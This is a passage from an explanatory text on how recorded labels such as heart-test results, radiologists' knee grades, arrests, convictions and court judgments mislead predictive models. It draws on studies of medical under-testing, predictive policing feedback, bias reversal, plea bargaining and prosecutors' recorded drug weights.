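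Most of these gaps leave events unrecorded, so the true rate was probably higher and the evidence that patients were under-tested stronger. The gaps would cause more trouble if someone used the recorded events as labels and compared groups of patients. People who are less likely to return to the hospital would have fewer recorded events, so a model trained on those labels would predict a lower risk for them.

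### Comparing busy and quiet testing shifts

A high event rate shows that patients were at risk, but not that a test would have helped them. To find out, Mullainathan and Obermeyer used differences between the teams, mostly nurses, who assess patients on arrival. Some shifts sent more patients for heart tests than others. Patients don't choose which team is on duty, so among people who arrive at the same hour and on the same day of the week, the shift they get is close to random. For each patient, the researchers measured the shift's testing rate from its other patients. They then compared what happened over the following year to similar people who arrived during high-testing and low-testing shifts.

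Across all patients, arriving on a high-testing shift made no detectable difference to heart problems or deaths. An administrator could easily conclude that the extra tests were a waste. But among the highest-risk fifth, one-year mortality was 2.6 percentage points lower on the highest-testing shifts than on the lowest, a fall of 34%. (The fifths refer to the risk levels of tested patients, so this group is much smaller than a fifth of everyone who came in.)

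That effect is surprisingly large. For a high-risk patient arriving on a Monday evening, the chance of a test was 16.8% on the lowest-testing tenth of shifts and 19.9% on the highest. If testing differed only by that much, most of the extra tests would have had to save a life to produce the effect. Another estimate in the paper shows more variation between shifts, but the effect would still be large for a treatment that the researchers assume reduces the harm from a blockage by 25%. Teams that order more heart tests may also care for heart patients better in other ways. The researchers reply that better care in general should have helped lower-risk patients too, but those patients did not benefit. This makes the direction of the result fairly convincing, though its size remains doubtful.

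Estimates of how many more people should be tested are even less certain. Depending on the assumptions, the missing tests amount to between 15.6% and 99.5% of the number doctors performed. The researchers also repeated the first part of the analysis on 4.4 million visits by Medicare patients across the country. They judged 52.6% of tests to be wasteful and put the missing tests at 17.9% or more of those performed. The Medicare data came from insurance claims, which lacked the laboratory results needed to confirm diagnoses and the shift times needed for a natural experiment.

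Hospitals earn money from tests, which could explain the over-testing but not why doctors failed to test high-risk patients. Mullainathan and Obermeyer therefore looked for mistakes in judgement by fitting a series of models with different numbers of variables. The model that best predicted the test results used 224 variables, while the one that best predicted whom doctors tested used only 49. Doctors weighted most of those 49 sensibly, but they gave too much weight to chest pain and other typical symptoms, and largely ignored the remaining variables. A model trained to predict doctors' test orders would learn to make the same mistakes.

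### Pain reports and radiologists' grades

Patients with knee osteoarthritis can report their pain, which no doctor can measure for them. Doctors usually judge the severity of the disease from an X-ray, which a radiologist grades from 0 to 4 on the Kellgren–Lawrence scale. Researchers developed this scale decades ago in White British populations. In the United States, Black patients report more pain than other patients with the same grade. Many researchers inferred that the extra pain came from outside the knee, from causes such as stress or isolation. That inference depends on the grade capturing all the painful damage an X-ray can show.

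Emma Pierson and co-authors tested this assumption in *Nature Medicine* in 2021. They used data from a federally funded study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or a high risk of it. Participants had X-rays and reported their pain at set intervals, so the labels did not depend on which patients a doctor chose to examine. After removing incomplete records, the researchers trained a neural network on the X-rays of 2,877 participants and tested it on the other 1,295.

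The network's main task was to predict a patient's own pain score for each knee, which runs from 0 to 100, with lower scores meaning more pain. But the researchers also trained it to reproduce radiologists' findings. In simplified notation, training minimised:

(Y − Ŷ)² + λ · Σ<sub>j</sub> (C<sub>j</sub> − Ĉ<sub>j</sub>)²

Y is the reported pain score, each C is a radiologist's rating of one of 19 features (including the Kellgren–Lawrence grade), the hats mark predictions, and λ sets how much the ratings count. The ratings helped the network learn what matters in a knee X-ray, and the researchers chose the final version by how well it predicted pain. The model therefore still depended on professional judgement, though less than one trained on grades alone. Some of the ratings also counted untested patients as healthy, because radiologists had rated most of the features only in people who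 developed osteoarthritis during the study, and the researchers entered zeros for everyone else.

They then asked how much of the difference in pain between groups remained when they compared people with the same severity score. A smaller remaining gap means that visible differences in the knee account for more of the original difference.

| Groups compared | Gap in pain score | Gap at the same radiologist's grade | Gap at the same model score | Share accounted for by grade | Share accounted for by model |
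|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black and other patients | 10.6 | 9.7 | 6.1 | 9% | 43% |
| Lower and higher income | 4.2 | 3.5 | 2.9 | 16% | 32% |
| Without and with a college degree | 5.3 | 4.9 | 3.7 | 8% | 30% |

The difference in the first row is well beyond what chance would produce, with plausible ranges of 3% to 16% for the grade and 33% to 56% for the model. In the 22% of cases with an MRI, radiologists' readings of these more detailed scans accounted for only 2% of the racial difference, compared with 52% for the model.

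This could affect who gets surgery, because patients with worse grades are more likely to get a knee replacement. The researchers simulated a rule that made a knee eligible for surgery if it had severe pain and severe damage. When they used the model's score instead of the radiologist's grade, while classing the same number of knees as severely damaged, the share of Black patients' knees that were eligible rose from 11% to 22%. In the data, Black patients had lower odds of knee surgery than other patients and about twice the odds of taking opioids.

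*Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning* uses the study as its main example of a model built to reduce a health disparity. At the time, most fairness research looked for disparities that models cause. Using reported pain as the label revealed some of the illness in Black patients that the spending label had hidden.

### The case for predicting outcomes

Developers often get medical labels by asking doctors to examine cases and record what they see. In their talk slides, *Diagnosing Physician Error with Machine Learning*, Obermeyer and Mullainathan call these "human labels" and give the example of a well-known system that detects eye disease in diabetics. According to their 2017 paper, a Google team built the system to read photographs of the retina, and it was at least as accurate as doctors. In the slides, they object that such a system learns to automate human judgement,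 including its errors, and spreads those errors to every hospital that uses it. They propose that AI learn "from nature, not humans".

The heart and knee studies support this argument. A network trained only to copy the Kellgren–Lawrence grade could at best match the radiologists, whose grades account for 9% of the racial gap in pain. It would pass any test that used those grades as the answers. The X-rays contained signs of pain, but nobody could have found them by asking radiologists to label more images. Similarly, a model trained to predict which patients doctors test could not have identified the high-risk patients whom doctors overlook.

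Training AI to copy doctors still makes sense where doctors are usually right. Obermeyer accepts in *Where machine learning fits into health and economics* that automation can lower costs and remove random variation between doctors, which would be valuable in a clinic with no eye specialist. Outcomes can also be slow to appear or hard to collect, whereas a panel of doctors can label thousands of photographs in a few weeks.

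Most outcome data also depend on human judgment, so "nature" is an optimistic name for them. The heart model learned from stents, which cardiologists decide to insert. Obermeyer's slides describe newer work that predicts sudden cardiac death from 401,765 ECGs, using death certificates as the label. Death itself involves very little professional opinion, but a doctor or coroner has to decide that a particular death was sudden and cardiac, often with little evidence. These labels are useful because their errors come from different people, at a different time, than errors in the original diagnosis. If an emergency doctor overlooks a heart attack in March and someone else writes the death certificate in April, comparing the certificate with her diagnosis can reveal the mistake. The comparison would not work if the later record repeated the earlier diagnosis.

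### Biased reports and uncertain benefits

People with the same knee damage can report different levels of pain, because they describe pain differently and because stress or low mood can make it hurt more. *Disparities in Clinical and Experimental Pain Between Non-Hispanic White and Asian American* (Lee, Kwoh and colleagues, 2025) was a pilot study of 40 people with knee pain, designed to examine whether psychological factors help explain differences between groups. These factors included catastrophising, the tendency to dwell on pain and expect the worst from it. If a group reports more pain for reasons unrelated to the knee, a model could learn to associate that group's typical X-rays with pain and treat a difference in reporting as physical damage.

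Pierson and co-authors checked for this in several ways. The model's score still predicted pain among people of the same race, income and education, and it outperformed the radiologist's grade within every group they examined. The relationship also remained after they adjusted for body mass index and the place where patients had their X-rays. The most persuasive evidence comes from a version trained without Black patients, which could not have learned how they report pain but still accounted for 2.3 times as much of the racial gap in pain as the grade did. Versions trained on equally large but diverse samples accounted for 4.9 times as much on average. They may have learned to recognise kinds of damage that are more common in Black patients, though differences in reporting could also explain some of the improvement.

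Even so, the full model explained only 16% of the variation in pain between knees, compared with 10% for the grade, so it is a poor basis for telling an individual patient how much her knee should hurt. More than half of the racial gap also remained, which could reflect causes outside the knee or damage that X-rays do not show. The researchers could not say which features of the image the network relied on.

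A more accurate prediction of risk would not be enough to decide whom to treat, because a high-risk patient can gain much less from treatment than a moderate-risk one. The shift comparison in the heart study addresses this by measuring what happened when similar patients got more testing. But it applies only to patients whose chance of a test depended on who was on duty, not to those every team would have left untested. Some of those patients may have been untested for good reasons.

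The knee study has no such comparison. Pierson and co-authors call their analysis of surgery speculative, because they did not observe how surgeons decide or what happened to the patients whom the new score would make eligible. Replacing a knee relieves pain by removing damaged tissue, so it may well help people whose damage the standard grade misses. But no trial has shown that the benefit of surgery varies with how the knee looks on an X-ray, whether measured by the standard grade or the new score. To find out, researchers would have to take patients with severe pain, a mild grade from a radiologist and a high model score, and randomly assign some to surgery.

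## Arrests used as a measure of crime

Tools that predict reoffending learn from arrests because a court can't rely on a defendant to say whether he committed another crime after release. According to Fogliato, Xiang and colleagues (2021), in *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense*, institutions increasingly use these tools before trial, at sentencing and in parole decisions. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) describes their output as the likelihood of a new arrest for a misdemeanor or felony within two years. In the training data, a past defendant's label is 1 if police arrested him again in that time and 0 if they did not. Earlier arrests are also among the usual inputs, along with employment, gang membership and behaviour in prison.

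### Between an offence and an arrest

Before the police can make an arrest, they have to find out about the offence. A robbery victim may report the crime, unless she fears revenge or thinks a report is pointless. People rarely report someone for buying cocaine for personal use, so the police mostly learn of such offences by patrolling and searching. An officer who sees an offence can ignore it, give a warning or make an arrest. If the offender has already left, the police have to identify and find him, which they call clearing the case.

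*Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, 2023) cites two studies showing that where police patrol affects who is arrested or ticketed. In Seattle, the concentration of police in certain areas led to higher arrest rates for Black people who delivered drugs than for White people who did the same. The other study used mobile phone movements to measure driving speeds, and found that the number of speeding tickets varied between neighbourhoods even after adjusting for how much people sped.

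Surveys of victims can reveal violent crimes that the police never heard about. The 2021 study of arrests used only offences in police records. A follow-up, *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records* (Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues, 2023), added the National Crime Victimization Survey, which asks a national sample of Americans aged 12 and over about crimes against them and whether the police knew. The researchers used 11,145 incidents with a single offender from the survey to estimate how the chance of police finding out depends on the type of crime, any injuries or weapons, and who was involved. They then used these estimates to weight police records from 2006 to 2015, so that if police hear about half of all assaults of a certain kind, each one on record counts as two.

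| Offence | Police know (Black / White offenders) | Arrest, if police know | Arrest, all offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offence | 21% / 19% | 22% / 24% | 5% / 5% |
| Robbery | 55% / 51% | 17% / 33% | 9% / 17% |
| Aggravated assault | 63% / 60% | 40% / 56% | 25% / 34% |
| Simple assault | 47% / 45% | 38% / 50% | 18% / 22% |

Overall, slightly more than half of these offences never reached the police, and about 20% led to an arrest, which is the recording rate per offence. The true rate may be lower, because the researchers assumed that police record every crime they hear about. They did not consider wrongful arrests, so the study gives no estimate of the false-record rate.

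Police made arrests for 21% of offences by White offenders and 17% of those by Black offenders. Much of this difference comes from the circumstances of the crimes. For aggravated assault, the odds of an arrest were nearly twice as high when the offender was the victim's partner as when he was a stranger, probably because the victim could name him. The odds were also more than twice as high when the victim was seriously injured. Once such circumstances were adjusted for, there was a clear racial difference only for robbery, where White offenders were still more likely to be arrested. However, the estimates depended on which kinds of crime were included. In assaults on Black victims, for example, White offenders were considerably more likely to be arrested than Black offenders, but in assaults on White victims there was almost no difference.

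These rates are per offence, but a risk tool's label describes a person. If each offence carried an independent 20% chance of arrest, someone who committed one offence in two years would have a 20% chance of re-arrest, and someone who committed ten would have an 89% chance. Re-arrest therefore identifies frequent offenders better than it shows whether someone has offended at all.

### Drug records in Oakland

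Drug possession has no victim to interview, but people may admit to drug use in a confidential health survey. In *To predict and serve?*, Lum and Isaac (2016) combined the 2011 National Survey on Drug Use and Health with a synthetic population that matched the demographics of Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a grid laid over the city, then compared these estimates with police records of drug crime.

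The survey-based estimates of drug use were spread fairly evenly across Oakland, with more users where more people lived. The police records for 2010 were concentrated in West Oakland and around International Boulevard, where most residents had low incomes and were not White. These areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the rest of the city.

Lum and Isaac then ran these records through an algorithm published by PredPol, a company that sold crime-prediction software to police forces. The algorithm predicts the next day's crime rate in each square from the type, place and time of past crimes, and flags the squares with the highest predicted rates for extra patrols. Over the simulated year, it would have exposed Black residents to these patrols at roughly twice the rate of White residents, although estimated drug use was about the same in both groups.

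PredPol did not predict drug crime. The company told Mic, in *Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that drug offences "can be selectively enforced in different neighborhoods or by different officers." Lum and Isaac's study is therefore a poor guide to what PredPol's customers saw, but the company's statement supports their main point about the data. The Markup (2021) reports that few independent reviews of such software exist because companies have not released their raw data.

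Critics also pointed out that people do not always take drugs where they live. Lum replied in the Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* that about 65% of the recorded incidents were for possession, and that most drug use takes place indoors, in homes or at social events. The remaining incidents are harder to compare with a survey of users, because dealers may gather in a few places and sell to people from all over the city. That could explain part of the difference between the maps, but probably not a 200-fold difference.

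Arrests are likely to be a better measure of violent crime than of drug crime, at least for comparing groups. A robbery victim can call the police from any neighbourhood and describe the offender. For drug possession, the police choose where to look, and the survey suggests that they would find users almost anywhere. *One in Five*, from the US research and advocacy group The Sentencing Project, reaches a compatible conclusion from victim surveys and people's own reports of offending. It says higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher rates of offending for certain violent crimes in particular, and to a lesser extent for property crimes.

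### Patrols that add to the record

A prediction can also change the data used for the next one. Lum and Isaac simulated this by assuming that police would record 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and by feeding the extra records back into the algorithm each day. The predicted crime rate in the targeted squares rose further and further above the rate elsewhere.

Suppose Eastside and Westside each have 100 drug offences a month. One month the police happen to record 11 in Eastside and 10 in Westside, so the software assigns an extra patrol to Eastside. The patrol raises the count there by 20%, to about 13, while Westside stays at 10. Eastside now looks clearly worse and keeps the patrol. Westside never gets the patrol that would show it has just as much drug crime. If the police also add officers whenever the recorded gap grows, the gap can keep growing.

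This can happen without biased records, since the process here began with a chance difference of one offence. HRDAG likewise notes that patrols in the Oakland simulation would make even representative data unrepresentative. The strength of the effect in practice depends on the 20% figure, which Lum and Isaac assumed. Patrols may also deter some crime, which would lower the count and weaken the feedback. The feedback should also be weaker for burglaries and car thefts, which victims report whether or not an officer is nearby.

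An algorithm can be racially biased even if it doesn't use race data, although PredPol, according to The Markup, defended its software by saying that such an algorithm "eliminates the possibility for privacy or civil rights violations." The medical spending score left out race and was still biased, and the location of past crimes can reflect race too.

### When a useful predictor makes the score worse

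Developers usually give a model every input they have because they expect helpful inputs to improve its predictions and useless ones to have no effect. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues show that this can fail when the label is biased. Their rule is to leave out an input if, among people who are alike on all the other inputs, it is associated with more of the recorded outcome but less of the actual outcome, or the reverse.

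Suppose Eastside and Westside each have 500 frequent offenders and 500 occasional ones. Eastside has more police, who arrest 80% of its frequent offenders and 30% of its occasional offenders each year. Westside's police arrest 40% and 10%. Each person's rate of offending stays the same, and a court wants to know which of the people arrested last year are frequent offenders.

| | Eastside | Westside |
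|---|---|---|
| Frequent offenders arrested last year | 400 | 200 |
| Occasional offenders arrested last year | 150 | 50 |
| Share of those arrested who are frequent offenders | 73% | 80% |
| Share of those arrested who are re-arrested this year | 66% | 34% |

A model that uses only last year's arrest gives all 800 people a 56% risk of re-arrest. A model that also uses where they live gives 66% to those from Eastside and 34% to those from Westside. The second model predicts re-arrest much better and would score higher on held-out records. But people with a past arrest are less likely to be frequent offenders if they come from Eastside, because the police there also catch many people who offend only now and then. If the court detained the 250 people with the highest scores, all would come from Eastside and about 182 would be frequent offenders. Choosing 250 of the 800 at random would include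 about 188 frequent offenders, and choosing everyone from Westside would include 200.

Zanger-Tishler and colleagues derive the same result from a linear model in which every variable has a variance of 1. In it, α is the effect of neighbourhood policing on arrests, γ is the effect of a person's behaviour on arrests, and δ is how strongly past behaviour carries over into the future. If the neighbourhood itself has no effect on behaviour, then:

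Cov(future behaviour, neighbourhood | past arrests) = −α·γ·δ

This covariance with behaviour is negative whenever all three effects are positive. When each is 0.4, it is −0.064, whereas the corresponding covariance with future arrests is +0.310. If living in a heavily policed area does lead people to offend more, the covariance with behaviour rises and can become positive, and including the neighbourhood may then improve the score. More information also helps when errors in the label are random and unrelated to the inputs.

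Developers can use arrest records to calculate how a feature such as location is associated with arrests, but they have to assume how it is associated with actual offending. One study illustrated this with 25,918 felony arrests from a large US county. The data on re-arrest were real, but reoffending had to be simulated, and whether including location helped depended on the assumed relationship between location and crime. The model without location resembles many tools in common use, which rely on age and past arrests.

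They could check the argument more directly in health care, using the synthetic data from the 2019 study of medical spending. They trained one cost model on 128 measures of current health and another on 150 inputs, which also included past spending and demographic details. At every programme size they examined, the smaller model selected more patients who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and more Black patients.

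### Biased searches and lenient models

*Bias In, Bias Out?* (Rambachan and Roth, 2020) shows that a model trained on biased decisions can be biased in the opposite direction from those decisions, contrary to what many people expect. In the paper's main example, police officers search pedestrians who seem likely to be carrying contraband, but biased officers search Black pedestrians on less suspicion. Officers also notice things that are missing from the data, such as nervous behaviour. The labels cover only pedestrians who were searched, because only a search reveals whether someone was carrying contraband.

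Suppose officers stop 1,000 White and 1,000 Black pedestrians. In each group, 50 of the 100 people who behave suspiciously have contraband, as do 50 of the other 900, for a total of 100. Officers search every Black pedestrian but only the suspicious White pedestrians. A developer who doesn't know who behaved suspiciously could train a model in three ways.

| What the model predicts | White pedestrians | Black pedestrians |
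|---|---|---|
| Contraband, using only people who were searched | 50% | 10% |
| Whether officers searched the person | 10% | 100% |
| Contraband found, counting everyone not searched as zero | 5% | 10% |
| Actual share with contraband | 10% | 10% |

When trained only on searches, the model rates White pedestrians as five times as risky, because officers searched only the White pedestrians who looked suspicious. Its figure for Black pedestrians is correct because officers searched all of them. Rambachan and Roth prove that, in their setting, the more biased officers are against Black people, the lower the risk this kind of model assigns to them. They call this bias reversal. A model trained to predict who is searched inherits the officers' bias. So does a model trained on data that records a zero for everyone who was not searched, as medical datasets do when they count untested patients as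 healthy.

The researchers tested this on records of more than 350,000 searches under New York's stop-and-frisk programme from 2008 to 2013. They deleted the results of some searches to simulate officers with different degrees of bias, and withheld the officers' stated reasons for each stop from the model. As the simulated bias against Black people grew, the model placed fewer of them in the riskier half of its predictions when it learned from search results alone, but more of them when it learned from either of the other labels.

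The reversal requires that officers know something relevant that the data lack and record honestly what they find. If an officer plants drugs or ignores those he finds on White pedestrians, the search result itself is biased. The model must also have race as an input or be able to infer it from other inputs. Otherwise the effect can be in either direction.

A model that predicts re-arrest combines both kinds of bias. If judges release Black defendants before trial only when they seem especially safe, the Black defendants in the training data will reoffend less than average, and a model may learn a lower risk for Black defendants as a group. But police determine which new offences lead to an arrest, and a released defendant who offends without being caught is labelled the same as one who does not reoffend. Heavier policing of Black neighbourhoods would therefore raise the predicted risk for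 Black defendants. There is no reason to expect the two effects to cancel out.

### Re-arrest, violent re-arrest and re-conviction

A developer can make a risk score less dependent on patrols by predicting only violent re-arrests. This also suits a judge worried about public safety, since a score for any re-arrest can be high because someone is likely to be caught with drugs. But the more meaningful data are less plentiful, as *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* notes. If police re-arrested 400 of 1,000 defendants for any offence but only 50 for violence, the model would have an eighth as many re-arrests to learn from. The label would still miss most violent offences.

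Counting re-convictions instead of re-arrests excludes some wrongful arrests, because a case has to get through the courts first. But it misses more real offences, including those in cases that prosecutors drop. Most convictions also rest on guilty pleas that no trial has tested. Courts rarely convict people whom the police have not caught, so differences in policing affect conviction data too. Because cases take time, a two-year follow-up will miss some offences that later end in a conviction.

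Tools that predict reoffending use different labels. RisCanvi, which prisons in Catalonia have used since 2009, is based on return to prison. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) points out that returning to prison does not always mean reoffending, since people can go back for other reasons, such as breaking the terms of their release. The paper also argues against using re-arrest, the label for the widely studied American tool COMPAS, because arrests have not gone through judicial scrutiny and arrest rates often differ between groups. It says re-arrest labels can reinforce bias through feedback. The European Union's AI Act classifies tools that predict reoffending as high-risk and requires their developers to reduce this risk of feedback.

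Since every available label has faults, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends checking whether conclusions about a tool hold across several labels, such as re-arrest and failure to appear in court. It also suggests studying the tool's effect on crime rates and collecting new data where existing records are inadequate. *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) proposes testing whether a model predicts re-arrest better than it predicts that a defendant is under 25. If it does not, it may do little more than flag young people. A model could pass this test and still mostly predict whom the police will catch, so a stronger test would compare its scores with offences that people report in confidential surveys.

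## Verdicts, guilty pleas and settlements

Both sides can challenge the evidence before a court decides, so a conviction seems to be a more careful label than an arrest. But people can interpret the same conviction as a record of what happened, what the prosecution proved, what the law requires or what the parties agreed.

Suppose a man in the United States sold 300 grams of crack cocaine over a year. The police seized 40 grams, and a believable witness can account for another 100, so the prosecutor can prove 140 grams. Federal law sets a minimum sentence of five years for 28 grams or more and ten years for 280 grams or more, so a court that accepts this proof must normally impose at least five years. To avoid a trial, the prosecutor agrees to a guilty plea for 20 grams, which carries no minimum. The court file then lists 20 grams, and a model trained on it learns that figure.

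Acquittals are just as ambiguous, because a criminal court acquits if the prosecution fails to prove guilt beyond reasonable doubt and does not have to find the defendant innocent. *Legal Fact Prediction* (2024) defines a "legal fact" as one that a judge determines from the evidence the parties present, so an event that nobody can prove is not a legal fact. In the earlier formula, each acquittal of a guilty person lowers the recording rate.

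### Guilty pleas and the sentence risked at trial

Few defendants test the evidence at trial. According to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guilty Pleas and Trials by Type of Crime*, 97.7% of the 66,662 federal cases reported to it for the 2025 fiscal year ended in a guilty plea, and 2.3%, or about 1,500, went to trial. The plea rate was 74.8% for murder, 94.6% for robbery, 97.9% for drug trafficking and 99.7% for immigration offences. The figures cover only sentenced cases, so they leave out acquittals and dismissals.

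Guilty pleas were already common in 1991, when the federal rate was 85.4%, according to the National Law Review. FOX 35 Orlando's *Trial or deal?* links the rise to mandatory minimums and other tough sentencing laws passed in the 1970s and 1980s. It also notes that nobody gathers equivalent figures for all state courts, which handle most American criminal cases.

In charge bargaining, a prosecutor drops a charge or replaces it with a lesser one in return for a guilty plea. An armed robber may plead guilty to unarmed robbery. His record then understates what he did, and a model that uses past convictions to predict how dangerous people are will underestimate his risk. A prosecutor can also start with a more serious charge than the evidence supports, so that the defendant will accept the one the prosecutor expected to prove. The recorded offence can therefore be more serious than what the defendant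 did.

This is a problem even for researchers who use the charge only as a control. Starr and Rehavi (2013), in *Mandatory Sentencing and Racial Disparity*, criticised studies that compared the sentences of Black and White defendants with the same "presumptive sentence", which is the sentence that sentencing rules recommend for the recorded offence. Charging decisions, plea bargains and findings of fact help determine that recommendation. If prosecutors bring more serious charges against Black defendants for the same conduct, such a comparison will miss the difference. A fairness test that compares a model's predictions for defendants with the same recorded charge will miss it too.

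A defendant who rejects a plea offer usually risks a longer sentence at trial. *Understanding Attorneys' Plea Advice* describes the argument that the difference in sentences can be large enough to coerce people, including innocent people, into pleading guilty. The US Supreme Court has ruled that a plea is not involuntary merely because the defendant preferred the certainty of a lighter penalty to the risk of a harsher one.

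Suppose a defendant faces 10 years in prison if a jury convicts him, and the prosecutor offers one year for a guilty plea. If he only wants to minimise his expected time in prison, he should accept whenever he puts the chance of conviction above 10%. If the sentence after trial were 20 years, that threshold would fall to 5%. A guilty man with an 80% chance of conviction and an innocent man with a 15% chance would both plead guilty, and their records would look the same. Longer sentences after trial therefore tend to raise both the recording rate and the false-record rate.

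### False convictions in the exoneration registry

The National Registry of Exonerations, a project of three universities, keeps the best-known American list of false convictions. Its *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts 3,646 exonerations from 1989 through 2024. Of the 147 exonerations in 2024, 35% were cases in which no crime had taken place, and 71% involved official misconduct, such as hiding evidence that helped the defence.

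About 24% of known exonerees had pleaded guilty, according to *Understanding Attorneys' Plea Advice*. In Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, scores of people pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory had tested what they were carrying, and the tests later found no illegal drugs. The National Registry of Exonerations' *Drug Cases 2016* explains that most of these defendants took a deal at their first court appearance rather than spend months in jail awaiting trial and then risk years in prison. Many had probably heard that a quick roadside test had come back positive, and some may have believed that they were carrying drugs.

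These pleas came to light only because the county's laboratory kept testing after the cases had closed, which is highly unusual. The National Registry of Exonerations (2015) expected that the same practice across the country would uncover thousands of false drug convictions, though this is an informed guess. Few such cases surface elsewhere because a laboratory that stops testing when a defendant pleads guilty cannot produce a result that contradicts the plea.

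The registry cannot provide a false-record rate because it counts only mistakes that someone discovered and persuaded the authorities to accept, which is more likely in some cases than in others. Murder cases make up 39% of its entries but only a small share of criminal court cases. Innocence organisations or prosecutors' review units took part in 63% of the 2024 exonerations, and they have more reason to spend years on a life sentence than on a short one that has already ended. Appeals seldom reveal the mistakes that the registry misses. *Characteristics of exonerated cases of child sexual abuse* notes that American appeals generally deal with errors of procedure and rarely exonerate anyone.

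This is also why the gap between the 24% and the 97.7% doesn't show that pleas are more reliable than trial verdicts. People who plead guilty tend to get shorter sentences, and they leave no trial record in which a lawyer could later find an error. In 2015 the National Registry of Exonerations found pleas in only 10% of exonerations that did not involve drugs. The share is higher in drug cases, partly because a laboratory can prove the mistake cheaply.

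Exonerations are also recorded outcomes. *Confessions and Denials When Guilty and Innocent* notes that the registry has no clear outside proof of innocence for some of its cases. The Innocence Project, a legal organisation, lists only people whom DNA has cleared. Its evidence is stronger but covers a narrower range of crimes, since 97% of the people on its list had been convicted of sexual assault, murder or both, according to its *Research Resources*.

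### Crack-cocaine weights after the 2010 reform

US federal sentencing uses the total weight of drugs the defendant was responsible for trafficking, which can be far more than the police seized. Prosecutors can use informants' testimony about earlier sales, and they can attribute the whole amount that a group trafficked to each of its members. If the police seized nothing for a laboratory to weigh, the court estimates the quantity.

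*Racial Disparities in Federal Sentencing* (Tuttle, 2025) compares these weights in 50,273 federal crack cases before and after a change in the law. Until 2010, 50 grams of crack triggered a minimum sentence of ten years. The Fair Sentencing Act raised the threshold to 280 grams, an amount at which the earlier records show no unusual cluster of cases.

| Recorded weight | Share of cases, 1999–2010 | Share of cases, 2011–2015 |
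|---|---|---|
| 50 to 60 g | 7.1% | 6.6% |
| 60 to 100 g | 12.4% | 11.6% |
| 100 to 280 g | 19.0% | 17.7% |
| 280 to 290 g | 0.5% | 3.8% |
| 290 to 1,000 g | 9.0% | 10.3% |

The share of cases just above the new threshold rose nearly eightfold. Decreases in the share of cases between 50 and 280 grams equal about 80% of that rise, which suggests that most of the extra cases would previously have had lower weights.

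Tuttle found a cluster at 280 grams in prosecutors' case files but not in records of drug seizures, and found no increase in the amounts that people reported using or selling. If dealers or the police had caused the change, it should have appeared earlier in the process. About 30% of prosecutors with at least ten drug cases after 2010 had an unusually high share in the 280-gram range. This figure is rough because most of these prosecutors had only a few relevant cases, but other statistical methods gave between 22% and 30%. Prosecutors who had favoured the old 50-gram threshold also tended to favour the new one.

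Two possible explanations for the extra cases at 280 grams do not fit the table. The first, in the prosecutors' defence, is that these defendants had sold much more than 280 grams and prosecutors proved only as much as they needed. If prosecutors had done the same before 2010, many of the extra cases should have come from just above the old threshold, but the share at 50 to 60 grams fell by only half a percentage point. The second is that defendants negotiated larger weights down to 280 grams, but the share above 290 grams rose. The increase at 280 grams was also larger in cases that went to trial (6.7 percentage points), where no plea agreement could have produced it.

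The Supreme Court then ruled in *Alleyne v. United States* (2013) that a jury must find, beyond reasonable doubt, any fact that raises a minimum sentence. Previously, a judge could decide the weight and only had to find it more likely than not. In prosecutors' files, the share of cases at 280 to 290 grams fell from 9.1% in 2011–2013 to 6.8% in 2014–2016. Tuttle also estimates a sudden drop at the date of the ruling, but the estimate is too imprecise to show how large the drop was. The fall suggests that some of the earlier weights rested on evidence that would not have convinced a jury.

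The increase was 3.4 percentage points for Black and Hispanic defendants and 1.4 for White defendants. Before 2010, the two groups had almost identical distributions of recorded weights between 60 and 280 grams, so a difference in how much they sold is unlikely to explain the gap. The gap was larger in states where people searched Google more often for a racial slur. Tuttle treats this as suggestive evidence of prejudice and notes that such comparisons prove it only under strong assumptions.

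Nobody knows how much each defendant sold, so the study cannot show which weights are false, just as higher coding intensity in Medicare does not show which diagnoses are false. The study does show that the recorded weight depends partly on its legal consequences. A sentencing model that takes this weight as an input will treat a prosecutor's decision as a measurement of the defendant's conduct. The model's results will also seem to confirm that defendants with heavier recorded weights get longer sentences only because of the weight, when some prosecutors may have chosen the weight to get the sentence.

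### Which civil disputes reach judgment

Parties in civil cases can settle, usually without a court finding about who was right. The settlement amount reflects the harm, each side's legal costs and each side's guess about the verdict. A model trained on judgments learns nothing from settled disputes, which differ from those that courts decide.

The classic explanation comes from Priest and Klein (1984), in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation*. Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, set out the model and review four decades of evidence on it. Each dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff wins if the position is beyond a certain point. Both sides know where that point is, but each estimates the position of their own case with some error. They go to trial if:

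P<sub>p</sub> − P<sub>d</sub> > (C − S) / J

P<sub>p</sub> is the plaintiff's estimate of the chance that the plaintiff will win, and P<sub>d</sub> is the defendant's estimate of the same chance. C is the two sides' combined cost of a trial, S is their combined cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake.

For a $100,000 claim in which a trial costs each side $15,000 and a settlement costs each side $5,000, the right-hand side is (30,000 − 10,000) / 100,000, or 20 percentage points. In both cases below, the plaintiff's reading of the facts favours the plaintiff more than the defendant's reading does, by one standard deviation of their usual error.

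| | Close case | Clear case |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's estimate that the plaintiff will win | 50% | 99.9% |
| Defendant's estimate that the plaintiff will win | 16% | 97.7% |
| Least the plaintiff will accept | $40,000 | $89,900 |
| Most the defendant will pay | $26,000 | $107,700 |
| Result | Trial | Settlement |

When the facts are near the legal standard, a modest disagreement about them puts the two sides' estimates of the plaintiff's chance of winning 34 percentage points apart, and there is no payment that both would prefer to a trial. When the facts are far beyond the standard, the same disagreement puts the estimates only about two points apart, and both sides would prefer any payment between $89,900 and $107,700 to a trial.

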